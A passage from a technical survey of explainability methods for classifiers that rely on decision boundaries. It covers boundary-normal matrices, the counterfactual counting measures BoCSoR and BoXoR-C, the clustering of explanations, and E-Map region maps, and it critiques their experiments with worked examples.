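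The tests covered only integrated gradients and used only artificial data. The largest dataset consisted of simulated brain images with 5,290 features, 53 of which carried information about the class. On the two-feature datasets, the boundary points matched the exact boundary computed by another program. The evidence for the attributions is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which the attributions had consistent signs with the nearest baseline but not with a distant one.

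### Combining normals from the whole boundary

Squared entries of the normal also appear in a much older method that uses the whole boundary. In *Feature Extraction Based On Decision Boundaries*, Lee and Landgrebe (1993) wanted to replace measurements of farmland in dozens of wavelength bands with a few new features, each a weighted sum of the old ones, without losing accuracy. They wanted to compress the data, not to explain a classifier, but their method requires finding the directions that affect the classifier's decisions.

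A direction is redundant if removing an input's component in that direction never changes the input's class. Any direction perpendicular to every normal to the decision boundary is redundant. Removing the component moves the input along a straight line, which would have to cross the boundary for the class to change, but the line is parallel to the boundary wherever they meet, so it cannot cross.

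To find the redundant directions, they combine the normals in a matrix:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{K}\int_S n(x)\,n(x)^{\mathsf T}\,p(x)\,dx, \qquad K = \int_S p(x)\,dx$$

Here $S$ is the boundary, $n(x)$ is the unit normal at $x$, and $p(x)$ is the data density, which gives more weight to parts of the boundary with more data nearby. The outer product $n n^{\mathsf T}$ is the matrix with $n_i n_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Its diagonal entries are the squares $n_i^2$, which add up to 1 because $n$ has unit length.

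For any direction $v$ of length 1, $v^{\mathsf T}\Sigma v$ is the weighted average of $(n \cdot v)^2$. It is zero only if $v$ is perpendicular to the normals wherever there is data. An eigenvector of $\Sigma$ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue equals this average in that direction. Eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero are therefore redundant. Every normal is a combination of the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, so keeping only those preserves every decision. The number of eigenvectors kept is the smallest number of new features that can preserve every decision.

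In one of Lee and Landgrebe's examples, the boundary is a straight line with the normal $(-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0. One new feature is enough, namely the difference between the two original ones.

### The effective boundary

In practice, hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero. Lee and Landgrebe's main classifier models each class as a Gaussian distribution, and the boundary between two such classes is usually curved, so its normals point in many directions. Often, though, only a small, nearly flat part of the boundary runs between the two classes. Lee and Landgrebe call this part the effective decision boundary and ignore the rest. One definition keeps only the part inside the regions that contain 99.9% of each class.

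Lee and Landgrebe discard misclassified and outlying training samples and pair each remaining sample with its nearest neighbour in the other class. They then compute the normal to the boundary where the line between the two samples crosses it, and add up the outer products of these normals to form a matrix. Their *Feature Extraction and Classification Algorithms for High Dimensional Data* (1993) describes how this can go wrong with classifiers that make no assumption about the shape of the classes, because outliers are then harder to remove. If two classes are far apart and a few members of one lie close to the other, they become the nearest neighbours of many samples, and the matrix mostly describes the boundary around these outliers. Choosing at random among several nearest neighbours reduces the problem but also brings in less relevant parts of the boundary.

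The crossing points do not have to be very precise. The same report varies their permitted error from 0.01 to 2 standard deviations of the features. With two new features, accuracy fell as the permitted error grew, but with three it was about 89% at every setting, compared with 90.4% with all 17 original features.

One of their experiments separated winter wheat from other crops in Kansas, using data from a spectrometer on a helicopter. Training used 400 samples of each class, and testing used the remaining 510 samples. A single new feature gave an accuracy of 93.4%, four gave 95.0%, and all 20 gave 95.4%. The first eigenvalue made up only 49.6% of the total, so an eigenvalue's share measures how much of the boundary faces a direction, not how much accuracy that direction provides. An older method based mainly on the difference between the class averages also needed only one feature.

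The method had a clearer advantage with a neural network. On four crop classes with 17 features, three new features gave 92.2% accuracy on test data, against 94.4% with all 17. Three features from discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate the class averages, gave 89.7%, and three from principal component analysis, which ignores the classes, gave 78.6%. Lee and Landgrebe trained a new network on each reduced set and compared its predictions with the true crops, so these figures do not measure fidelity to the original network. They published the neural-network version in *Decision boundary feature extraction for neural networks* (1997), and Woo and Lee (2017) later applied the method to deeper networks.

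### What the averages leave out

The matrix keeps some information that a plain average of the normals loses. For the loan rule, with 60 boundary points on the income edge and 40 on the savings edge, the mean normal of (0.6, 0.4) matches neither edge. The matrix is

$$0.6\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 0.4\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the normals of the two edges, and its eigenvalues are the edges' shares. This works only because the edges meet at a right angle. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are always perpendicular, so they cannot match the normals of two edges that meet at any other angle.

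The difference is greater when normals point in opposite directions. Suppose a bank approves applicants aged 25 to 65 and ignores their savings. At 25, getting older leads to approval, so the normal towards approval is (1, 0). At 65, it is (−1, 0). With equally many boundary points at both ages, the mean is (0, 0), as if age did not matter. The outer products are the same for both normals, so the matrix has a 1 for age and a 0 for savings on its diagonal. It shows that only age matters, but not that getting older leads to approval at 25 and rejection at 65.

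Lee and Landgrebe tested a similar case on artificial data, with one class in the middle and half of the other class on each side. The two classes had the same average, so discriminant analysis, which relies on differences between class averages, reached only 54.5% accuracy with its best single feature. The first eigenvector of the boundary matrix reached 92.8%.

Two quite different rules can still have the same mean and the same matrix. If the boundary points are spread evenly, this happens for a classifier that approves everything inside a square with sides parallel to the axes and one that approves everything inside a circle. Only one feature matters at a time along the square's sides, while both matter almost everywhere on the circle.

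| Rule | Normals at the boundary points | Mean | Diagonal of the matrix (other entries are 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan rule | 60% (1, 0), 40% (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Ages 25 to 65 | 50% (1, 0), 50% (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1, 0 |
| Square | 25% each of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Circle | every direction equally | (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 |

Neither average shows which inputs belong to which edge. An applicant at (2, 5) needs to know that income is the obstacle, but the figures 0.6 and 0.4 are the same for every applicant. Grouping the boundary points before averaging keeps this information. The loan rule then has one group with the normal (1, 0), whose members all have savings above 2, and another with the normal (0, 1), whose members all have incomes above 3. The age rule has two groups, whose normals have opposite signs, and the square has four groups.

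Lee and Landgrebe considered an earlier approach that divides the input space into regions and finds separate features for each. They kept a single set of features for the whole space, partly because dividing the space is difficult when the number of regions is unknown. For example, the normal to the circle turns steadily, so any choice of the number of regions would be arbitrary.

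## Grouping boundary points by the features that carry them across

Grouping boundary points requires a record of which features matter at each point. The normal vector is one such record, but estimating it can take many queries. A coarser record marks each feature yes or no, where yes means that changing that feature alone switches the class. It takes one query per feature and works for any classifier that returns a class.

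### The Boundary Crossing Solo Ratio

Alfeo, Zippo and colleagues (2023), in *From local counterfactuals to global feature importance*, devised a measure of this kind to explain classifiers of brain scans. They call it the Boundary Crossing Solo Ratio, or BoCSoR. Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi later used the same measure for their ranking. For two classes $O$ and $C$, it works as follows:

1. Measure the distance from every case in $O$ to the nearest case in $C$. Keep the cases whose distance is below a chosen percentile of these distances.
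2. For each case kept, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in $C$ and place evenly spaced points along the line to each. Of the points that the classifier assigns to $C$, take the one closest to the case as its counterfactual.
3. In the counterfactual, set one feature back to its original value. If the classifier's answer returns to $O$, the feature is relevant for this case. Do the same for every other feature.
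4. For each feature, count the cases for which it is relevant.

If $B$ is the set of cases kept, and $r_i(b)$ is 1 when feature $i$ is relevant for case $b$ and 0 otherwise, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\text{BoCSoR}_i = \sum_{b \in B} r_i(b)$$

Despite its name, this is a count. Dividing it by the number of cases in $B$ gives the share of cases for which the feature is relevant.

Because the percentile rule is relative, it keeps a fifth of the cases at the 20th percentile however far apart the classes are.

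The procedure also uses "class" in two senses. The pseudocode selects cases and their neighbours by their true labels, but tests them by the classifier's predictions. The difference matters for misclassified cases. Suppose an applicant at (3.2, 2.5) has the label "refused", but the classifier follows the loan rule and approves them. The first point on the line to an approved neighbour is already approved, so it becomes the counterfactual. Setting either feature back to its original value still gives an approval, so neither feature is relevant and the applicant adds nothing to the counts. Misclassified cases often lie among cases of the other class, so the percentile rule is especially likely to select them.

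Some searches find no counterfactual, and those cases are excluded. In two brain-scan tasks, placing two points on each line produced a counterfactual for 53% and 39% of the selected cases. Ten points raised this to 88% and 86%, and twenty to 94% and 95%. Alfeo and colleagues used ten points.

### Changing one feature or undoing one

BoCSoR's pseudocode starts from the counterfactual, where all the changes are in place, and undoes one of them. The 2023 abstract describes the method as testing "a change in each feature in isolation", which could also mean changing one feature of the original case and leaving the rest alone.

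The two tests can give opposite results. For example, the refused applicant at (2, 1) has the counterfactual (3.5, 2.5). Raising only income gives (3.5, 1), and raising only savings gives (2, 2.5). The bank refuses both, so neither feature is relevant under the first test. The second test starts from the counterfactual, where undoing income gives (2, 2.5) and undoing savings gives (3.5, 1). The bank refuses these same two points, so both features are relevant under the second test.

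If the bank instead required an income of 3 *or* savings of 2, it would approve both mixed cases, and the results would swap.

| Rule | Relevant when changed alone | Relevant when undone alone |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 3 and savings of 2 | Neither | Both |
| Income of 3 or savings of 2 | Both | Neither |

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, call a feature's value a but-for cause of a prediction if changing that value alone changes the prediction. Changing one feature of the original case tests for but-for causes of the refusal, and so finds changes that are sufficient for approval. Undoing one feature of the counterfactual tests for but-for causes of the approval, and so finds changes that are necessary for it, given the other changes.

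Both tests miss features that can substitute for each other. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts 1 when $0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3 \ge 0.5$, where each feature is 0 or 1. If all three are 1, the sum is 0.6. Setting either $x_2$ or $x_3$ to 0 lowers it to 0.5, which still meets the threshold, so only $x_1$ can change the prediction on its own. But setting both $x_2$ and $x_3$ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.4 and changes the prediction.

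Another weakness of the undo test is that its result depends on how far the counterfactual lies past the boundary. Suppose a classifier approves when $0.9a + 0.1b \ge 1$, and the search moves from (0, 0) towards (2, 2). A coarse search might stop at (1.2, 1.2). Undoing $a$ leaves a sum of 0.12, which is refused, while undoing $b$ leaves 1.08, which is still approved, so only $a$ counts as relevant. A finer search might stop at (1.01, 1.01), where undoing $b$ leaves 0.909, which is also refused. Both features now count as relevant, although $a$ has nine times the weight of $b$. Placing more points on each line therefore finds more counterfactuals but also makes weak features look more important.

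The version of the measure for regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, uses the other test. In *Counterfactual-Based Feature Importance for Explainable Regression of Manufacturing Production Quality Measure*, Alfeo and Cimino (2024) copy one value at a time from a counterfactual into the original case. A feature is relevant if copying its value brings the prediction closer to the counterfactual's than to the original's. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

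A third option, used in *FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025), is to skip the tests and count how often each feature changes between a case and its counterfactuals. Counting would not work with BoCSoR's search, which moves every differing feature at once. FLEX relies on counterfactuals that change few features. On a dataset of 12,316 traffic accidents in Addis Ababa, most counterfactuals changed no more than two features. Across 200 severe accidents, the driver's experience changed most often, in 34% of the counterfactuals, but this share varied between accidents, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

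Because of that variation, Keshtmand and colleagues also computed the frequencies for smaller regions, each made of one accident and its four nearest neighbours. Driver experience changed most often in a region of drivers with less than a year's experience, while junction type changed most often in a region of drivers with more than ten years. With only five accidents per region, these results illustrate the method but provide little evidence about inexperienced or experienced drivers in general.

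### BoCSoR compared with SHAP

Alfeo and colleagues first tested BoCSoR on artificial data with 15 features. Five carried information about the class, and the other ten were combinations of those five with increasing amounts of noise. The researchers trained CatBoost (an ensemble of decision trees), a neural network and a Gaussian process. For all three classifiers, both BoCSoR and SHAP generally gave lower scores to the noisier features, and the two methods' scores were positively correlated.

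A second artificial dataset contained copies of the most and least informative features. BoCSoR gave the copied informative features higher scores than SHAP did, which Alfeo and colleagues take as evidence that BoCSoR handles correlated features better. But the experiment only establishes which features carry information, and each classifier may not have used every copy. A classifier can leave one of two identical features unused without losing accuracy, and a faithful explanation would then give that feature a low score.

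The brain scans came from the Human Connectome Project, a study of about 1,200 healthy adults. Each feature was the correlation between the activity of two brain regions, so the 246 regions gave 30,135 features, which is unusually many for such a test. The first task was to tell whether a person was looking at fearful faces or plain shapes. The second was to tell whether they were watching shapes that seemed to interact or shapes that moved at random. CatBoost, the classifier that Alfeo and colleagues chose to explain, was right 73% of the time on the first task and 80% on the second.

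BoCSoR and SHAP again partly agreed. On the faces task, they disagreed most about features strongly correlated with others, but the pattern was not clear on the second task. BoCSoR's most important connections involved regions that earlier research had linked to vision, faces and emotion. That makes the ranking plausible, but a classifier can also rely on connections that neuroscientists would not expect.

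The clearest difference was in speed:

| Data | SHAP | BoCSoR |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, first dataset | 41.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Artificial, second dataset | 39.1 s | 1.2 s |
| Brain scans, faces | 2,604 s | 185 s |
| Brain scans, moving shapes | 2,618 s | 170 s |

The SHAP times are for its general-purpose version, which treats the classifier as a black box. The gap would be smaller for tree-based classifiers such as CatBoost, because SHAP has a much faster version for them.

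Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi repeated the comparison with a neural network on five public datasets of 16 to 36 features. The similarity between BoCSoR's and SHAP's rankings ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, where 1 means identical. They also asked specialists in tissue-paper production to rate how much each feature should matter for the paper's bulk and strength. BoCSoR matched the ratings better than SHAP in most settings, but the ratings describe what affects the tissue paper, and the classifier may have learned something else.

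They also point out that points between two cases can be meaningless mixtures of categories, because the method gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. The undo test can also produce contradictions. For example, if the original person is married and the counterfactual is single, restoring only the "married" column produces someone who is both.

### From counts to groups

A BoCSoR score adds up the yes-or-no lists and discards them. In BoXoR-C, which they presented in September 2025 and published in January 2026, Maratea and Lugubre keep the lists and group the cases twice. They select cases, find counterfactuals and undo features in the same way as BoCSoR. (Their definition refers only to a case's class, without specifying whether this is the label or the prediction.) The rest of the procedure is as follows:

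1. Group the selected cases in feature space, using straight-line distance and Ward's rule.
2. Stack the lists of each group's members into a table $E$ of zeros and ones, with one row per case and one column per feature.
3. Describe each group by how common each feature is and how much the lists vary.
4. Put all the lists together and group them again in explanation space, using the Jaccard distance and complete linkage. Describe these groups in the same way.
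5. Compare the two groupings.

The Jaccard distance between two lists $e$ and $e'$ depends on how many relevant features they share:

$$d(e, e') = 1 - \frac{|e \cap e'|}{|e \cup e'|}$$

A list with only income and a list with both income and savings share one feature out of two, so their distance is 0.5. Lists with no feature in common have a distance of 1. Features absent from both lists do not count, so having many unused features does not make every pair look similar. Misclassified cases can produce empty lists. When both lists are empty, the fraction is 0/0, so the software needs a convention for their distance.

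For a group with $N$ members, the prevalence of feature $n$ is the share of members for which it is relevant, and its variance follows from that:

$$p_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} E_{mn}, \qquad \text{Var}_n = p_n(1 - p_n)$$

Maratea and Lugubre also report each group's Shannon entropy as a measure of how diverse its explanations are, but they do not write out the formula. A natural choice is

$$H = -\sum_r q_r \log_2 q_r,$$

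where $q_r$ is the share of members that have list $r$. Suppose a group has ten applicants, eight with only income on their list and two with both features. Income has a prevalence of 1 and a variance of 0, savings have a prevalence of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16, and the entropy is 0.72. If all ten had the same list, the entropy would be 0.

Maratea and Lugubre treat a feature as randomly distributed within a group if its variance is above 0.17, which means a prevalence between about 22% and 78%. But the variance depends only on the prevalence, so it can't show whether the feature is randomly distributed. If a group contains two kinds of applicant, half needing more income and half needing more savings, both features have the maximum variance of 0.25, even though every member has a clear explanation.

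### Two directions across the same boundary

Maratea and Lugubre run the procedure once for each direction of change, because the features that turn a refusal into an approval may differ from those that turn an approval into a refusal. Under the loan rule, the two sets of features can differ even at a single boundary point.

The line between a refused applicant at (2, 1) and an approved one at (4, 2.5) crosses the boundary at (3.33, 2), on the savings edge. Starting from the refused applicant, the counterfactual lies at or just past this point. Setting either income back to 2 or savings back to 1 leads to refusal, so both features are relevant. Starting from the approved applicant, the counterfactual has savings slightly below 2. Restoring savings to 2.5 leads to approval, but restoring income to 4 does not, so only savings are relevant.

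The normal at this point is (0, 1) in both cases. The lists differ because the undo test depends on where the search started as well as on the boundary. Different lists for the two directions therefore do not show that the classifier uses different features in each direction.

### What the groups contained

The experiments used three public datasets:

| Dataset | Cases | Classifier | Percentile |
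|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 48,842 | Logistic regression | 20th |
| Diabetes | 768 | XGBoost | 80th |
| Credit Risk | 32,581 | XGBoost | 20th |

Maratea and Lugubre raised the cutoff for closeness to the boundary to the 80th percentile for Diabetes because the dataset is small. This gave them about 246 boundary points, but it means that four-fifths of a class count as close to the boundary.

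The Adult classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the direction from high to low income, education was the most important feature overall. It was relevant for more than 80% of the largest group in feature space. Capital gains dominated a much smaller group, and two others had no clear pattern. In explanation space, the largest group centred on weekly working hours, two on education, one on capital gains and one on occupation. Maratea and Lugubre write that the two groupings did not clearly match.

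In the opposite direction, capital gains dominated three groups in feature space and the largest group in explanation space. Maratea and Lugubre conclude that education protects people from falling to a lower income and that the capacity to invest is a key factor in reaching a higher one. The method cannot support these conclusions, because it changes a classifier's inputs and records only its outputs.

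The results are also weak evidence about the classifier's logic. Logistic regression has a flat boundary with the same normal everywhere, so the features' weights cannot differ between groups or directions. The groups differ in how far their cases are from their neighbours in each feature. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 5. A refused applicant with income 2 and savings 2.5, whose approved neighbour is at (3, 2.5), gets a list with only income. Another at (3.5, 1), whose approved neighbour is at (3.5, 2), gets a list with only savings. BoXoR-C would put the two applicants in different groups, although the rule weighs income and savings equally for everyone. The Adult groups therefore describe where people lie in the data, not differences in the formula the classifier applies to them.

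The other two classifiers can have boundaries that change direction. For Diabetes, from diabetic to healthy, the largest group in explanation space centred on glucose and the number of pregnancies. Smaller groups featured skin thickness, age and family history. From healthy to diabetic, there were six groups. Two were large and equal in size, one centred on glucose and the other on body mass index and skin thickness. A medium-sized group centred on body mass index and pregnancies, and the other three were very small.

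For Credit Risk, income dominated the largest group in explanation space in both directions. In the risky-to-safe direction, another group centred on the size of the loan relative to income. The other four groups had only 17, 16, 12 and 5 cases. The group of 12 centred on the loan amount and the group of 5 on the borrower's length of employment. Maratea and Lugubre caution that such small groups may not generalise. They do not report repeating the analysis with other data splits or percentiles to see whether these groups reappear.

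In the Adult data, the average entropy was much lower in explanation space than in feature space. This is expected, since grouping cases by their lists puts similar lists together. It doesn't show that the groups in explanation space are better in any other respect.

### Grouping by position or by explanation

If similar cases have similar explanations, the two groupings should largely agree. Maratea and Lugubre name five measures of agreement. The adjusted Rand index is based on how many pairs of cases are together in both groupings or apart in both. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Normalised mutual information measures how much a case's group in one grouping reveals about its group in the other. Homogeneity is 1 if each group in feature space contains cases from only one group in explanation space, and completeness is 1 if no group in explanation space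 is split between groups in feature space. The V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness. The paper reports no values for these measures, so the only evidence on agreement is its description of the charts.

Eight boundary points of the loan rule show how the groupings can differ. Four are on the income edge, at (3, 2.5), (3, 3), (3, 9) and (3, 10), and four are on the savings edge, at (3.5, 2), (4, 2), (9, 2) and (10, 2). Grouping by normal vector recovers the two edges exactly. Grouping by position with Ward's rule gives the following results:

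| Number of groups | Groups by position | Adjusted Rand index with the two edges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The two far points on the income edge; the other six | 0.16 |
| 3 | The four points near the corner; each far pair | 0.09 |
| 4 | Each edge's near pair and far pair | 0.36 |

With two groups, the group of six has an average normal of (0.33, 0.67), which matches neither edge. With three, the group around the corner has an average normal of (0.5, 0.5). Every group lies on a single edge only when there are four. Homogeneity is then 1, but completeness is 0.5 because each edge is split between two groups. The adjusted Rand index is still low. A low index can therefore mean either that groups mix different explanations or that groups in different places share the same explanation, and only the first is a problem for the attributions.

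Amoukou and Brunel compared clustering by feature importance with clustering in feature space. Their method uses no boundary points, but it involves the same choice between the two spaces. In one of their functions, feature 6 determines whether features 1 and 2 or features 3 and 4 matter, so they knew the two relevant features for each input. Clustering by importance identified these features correctly 97% of the time, against 89% for clustering in feature space. On a second function, the figures were 86% and 74%. On a third, with four regions and products of features, they were only 67% and 65%.

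The first function illustrates the reason for the difference. All six features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so clustering in feature space is no more likely to divide the inputs by feature 6 than by any other feature. In explanation space, the average importances are (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3) when feature 6 is negative and (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3) when it is positive. The two sets of inputs therefore differ in whether the function uses features 1 and 2 or features 3 and 4.

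Clustering in explanation space can also miss differences in how a function behaves. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a function equal to feature 2 when feature 1 is positive and minus feature 2 when it is negative. Their importance measure squares the errors, so it is the same in both cases and clustering cannot separate them. Adding the signed errors to the measure fixes this.

BoXoR-C's lists have no signs either, so under the rule that approves applicants aged 25 to 65, refused applicants aged 20 and 70 both get a list with only age and end up in the same group. Running each direction separately does not separate them, because both go from refusal to approval. Grouping in feature space would probably separate them by age, as grouping by signed normals does, which is a good reason to look at both spaces, as BoXoR-C does.

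### Choosing the number of groups

Agglomerative clustering can stop at any number of groups. Maratea and Lugubre give no rule for choosing the number, noting only that the method lets the user control the level of detail. Amoukou and Brunel suggest checking how much the importances vary within each group. For the first function, the average variance was 0.002 when they clustered by importance and 0.012 when they clustered in feature space. Splitting a group tends to reduce its variance, so the user still has to decide when a further reduction justifies another group.

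Their experiments suggest that having too many groups does less harm than having too few. They ran k-means in explanation space with different numbers of groups and measured how often it identified the right features:

| Function | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, two regions | 98% | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| Second, two regions | 92% | 83% | 93% | 96% |
| Third, four regions | 57% | 62% | 59% | 64% |

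Merging two regions gives both a misleading average, whereas splitting one region only produces two groups with nearly the same attribution. But each group needs enough members for a reliable average, and a summary with twenty groups is harder to read than one with four.

With yes-or-no lists, there can be no more groups than there are different lists. Refused applicants under the loan rule can have only three useful lists: income, savings, or both. With eight features, as in the Diabetes data, 255 lists are possible.

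The choice of distance can also produce tiny groups. Complete linkage measures the distance between two groups by their farthest members, and lists with no common feature are always at a distance of 1, the maximum. A group whose lists contain only employment length is therefore at a distance of 1 from a group whose lists contain only income, and the two can merge only after all closer groups have merged. This may be why a group of five borrowers survived in the Credit Risk results. Asking for fewer groups would eventually force such a group to merge, but when several groups are all at a distance of 1, the distances don't determine which of them should merge.

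## Dividing the input space where the boundary changes direction

A group of boundary points has no borders, so it isn't obvious which group applies to a new applicant. *Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) divides the input space into regions and gives each region one list of feature weights. A doctor can look up a new patient's region and see which features matter there. The paper's algorithm, E-Map, places the borders where the decision boundary changes direction.

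### Cutting a box until its corners agree

The user chooses which features to explain and a range for each. E-Map then works as follows:

1. Treat the ranges as the sides of a box with one dimension per feature.
2. For every corner of the box, use growing spheres to find the nearest boundary point.
3. Classify random variations of that point and fit a linear model to the results. Its coefficients are the corner's vector.
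4. If the corners' vectors differ by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, keep the box.
5. Otherwise, average the vectors on each face of the box. Find the feature whose two opposite faces differ most, cut the box in half across it, and repeat from step 2 with each half.
6. Merge boxes whose vectors together stay within $\epsilon$. The merged boxes form a region.
7. Give each region the average of its boxes' vectors, weighted by volume.

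Chowdhury and colleagues call the linear model a tangent to the boundary, and its coefficients estimate the normal vector. They expected its results to be close to LIME's but to depend less on the sampling.

In the loan example, income and savings both range from 0 to 6, and each vector is scaled so that its entries add up to 1. The nearest boundary point to the corner (0, 0) is (3, 2), where the two edges meet, and a linear fit there gives (0.5, 0.5). The vector is (0, 1) at (6, 0), and (1, 0) at both (0, 6) and (6, 6). For income, the average vector is (0.75, 0.25) on the face where it is 0 and (0.5, 0.5) on the face where it is 6. For savings, the averages are (0.25, 0.75) on the face where it is 0 and (1, 0) on the face where it is 6. The savings averages are much further apart, so E-Map splits the savings range at its midpoint, 3.

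The cut misses the bank's actual threshold of 2, and later cuts can only come closer to it by halving. The border between approved applicants closer to the income edge and those closer to the savings edge causes more trouble. It is the diagonal line income − 3 = savings − 2, and boxes can follow a diagonal only in steps, so even this simple rule needs many boxes if the tolerance is small.

### The tolerance and the number of corners

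Chowdhury and colleagues describe the quantity that E-Map compares with $\epsilon$ as a standard deviation, but their formula is a sum of squared differences over all pairs of vectors:

$$\sigma_{EV} = \sum_{p_i,\,p_j \in EV}\ \sum_{m=1}^{d} (p_{im} - p_{jm})^2$$

Here $EV$ is the set of corner vectors, $d$ is the number of features, and $p_{im}$ is the entry for feature $m$ in vector $p_i$. In the loan example the sum is 5.5, counting each pair once.

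The difference matters because the sum grows with the number of pairs, and a box with $d$ features has $2^d$ corners. For $N$ vectors, the sum equals $N^2$ times their variance (the mean squared distance from the average vector). Chowdhury and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.6 in one experiment, which limits the typical distance from the average to $\sqrt{0.6}/N$. That is 0.19 for two features, 0.10 for three and 0.003 for eight. Vectors estimated from random samples will usually differ by more than 0.003 even where the boundary is perfectly flat. If the software follows the formula, it would keep cutting boxes because of sampling noise.

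The method also needs many queries because it runs growing spheres from every corner. A box has 256 corners for eight features and 16,384 for 14. Each corner needs at least two batches of samples, and Chowdhury and colleagues use 1,000 samples per batch, so the first step takes at least 512,000 queries for eight features and nearly 33 million for 14, before any linear fits. Each cut then adds half as many new corners as the original box had.

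Checking only the corners can also miss parts of the boundary. Suppose a bank's only stated requirement is an income of at least 3, but its model also refuses everyone within 0.5 of the point (4, 5). If the box runs from 0 to 10 for both features, the line where income is 3 is the nearest part of the boundary to each corner. All four vectors are (1, 0), so E-Map stops with a single region in which only income matters.

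### A map of a heart-disease classifier

Chowdhury and colleagues published a map for an XGBoost classifier that predicts heart disease. It covers three features: age, cholesterol, and the result of a resting electrocardiogram (ECG), coded 0, 1 or 2. E-Map produced eight boxes and merged them into four regions. Arranged by age and cholesterol, the regions are:

| Age | Cholesterol 126–285 | Cholesterol 285–364 | Cholesterol 364–564 |
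|---|---|---|---|
| 29–44 | ECG 0–1: region 4 | ECG 0–2: region 1 | ECG 1–2: region 2 |
| 44–63 | ECG 0: region 2 | ECG 1–2: region 4 | No region |
| 63–77 | ECG 0–1: region 3 | ECG 2: region 2 | ECG 2: region 4 |

Each region has its own weights:

| Region | Age | Cholesterol | Resting ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

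In the map, cholesterol has by far the most weight for a 40-year-old with a cholesterol level of 300. Age has the most weight for a 70-year-old with a cholesterol level of 200 and an ECG code of 0.

The map also has gaps, although the regions are supposed to fill the box. It covers only 14 of the 27 combinations of age range, cholesterol range and ECG code. For example, no region includes anyone aged between 44 and 63 with cholesterol above 364, or a 55-year-old with cholesterol of 240 and an ECG code of 1.

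Three of the eight boxes include only one ECG code, so they have zero volume and contribute nothing to an average weighted by volume. Two of these are among Region 2's three boxes, so the region's weights should come entirely from its third box, which covers people under 44 with cholesterol above 364. But the map also applies those weights to a 55-year-old with cholesterol of 240 and an ECG code of 0.

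The weights are all positive and add up to 1, so they do not show whether higher cholesterol makes a diagnosis more or less likely. The map also leaves out the classifier's other inputs. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that a feature missing from a map may be the one that drives the decisions.

E-Map cuts the input space first and merges afterwards, so every region has limits that a reader can check. Clusters formed in explanation space, such as those of Amoukou and Brunel, lack such limits. Other methods also divide the input space, but without searching for the decision boundary. *GLEAMS* (2024) repeatedly splits a box along the best dimension and fits a linear model to the classifier in each part. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions where different explanation methods agree, for instance by dividing the space with decision trees.

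### Tests on two medical datasets

Chowdhury and colleagues evaluated E-Map on data from 303 patients with suspected heart disease and 768 people tested for diabetes. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a neural network and an XGBoost classifier. They compared E-Map with SHAP and two methods based on LIME. SP-LIME picks a few varied inputs and explains each with LIME, while Guided-LIME does the same but chooses the candidate inputs in a more structured way. Each of these methods could use four representative inputs, and the researchers adjusted $\epsilon$ until E-Map returned four regions.

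They drew 500 random points from the box and used them to measure fidelity and informativeness. Informativeness was the average cosine similarity between a point's LIME explanation and the weights of its region, or of the nearest representative input for the other methods. They also scored compactness, which they call interpretability, as 1 divided by the number of figures a reader has to look at. These are the averages over the four classifiers:

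| Method | Fidelity, heart | Fidelity, diabetes | Informativeness, heart | Informativeness, diabetes | Compactness, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP-LIME | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.083 |
| Guided-LIME | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.083 |
| SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.083 |
| E-Map | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.017 |

(The paper's text puts E-Map's gain in fidelity over SP-LIME at 43%, but these figures give 76% for heart disease and 57% for diabetes.)

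E-Map clearly had higher fidelity than the other methods, but they were weak baselines. On the heart data, SP-LIME scored 0.49, about what random guessing would score with two classes. The comparison also omits the simplest baseline, predicting the more common class for every point. That baseline could score well too if the classifier assigns most of the box to one class.

The compactness scores suggest that the maps in this test had only three features, although Chowdhury and colleagues write that they used all the input features. The published heart map has eight boxes with six limits each and four lists of three weights, which makes 60 numbers. E-Map's score on both datasets is 0.017, or 1/60. SP-LIME's is 0.083, or 1/12, which fits four lists of three weights. With all eight diabetes features, SP-LIME would have scored 0.031, or 1/32. The results may therefore be of little use for judging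 maps with 8 or 14 features.

A second test compared the classifiers at a fixed tolerance of 0.6. Fidelity on the heart and diabetes data was 0.97 and 0.99 for logistic regression, 0.82 and 0.87 for the neural network, and 0.80 and 0.93 for XGBoost, but only 0.56 and 0.69 for the support vector machine. The support vector machine's maps were also the least compact, so the extra boxes did not make up for its more curved boundary.

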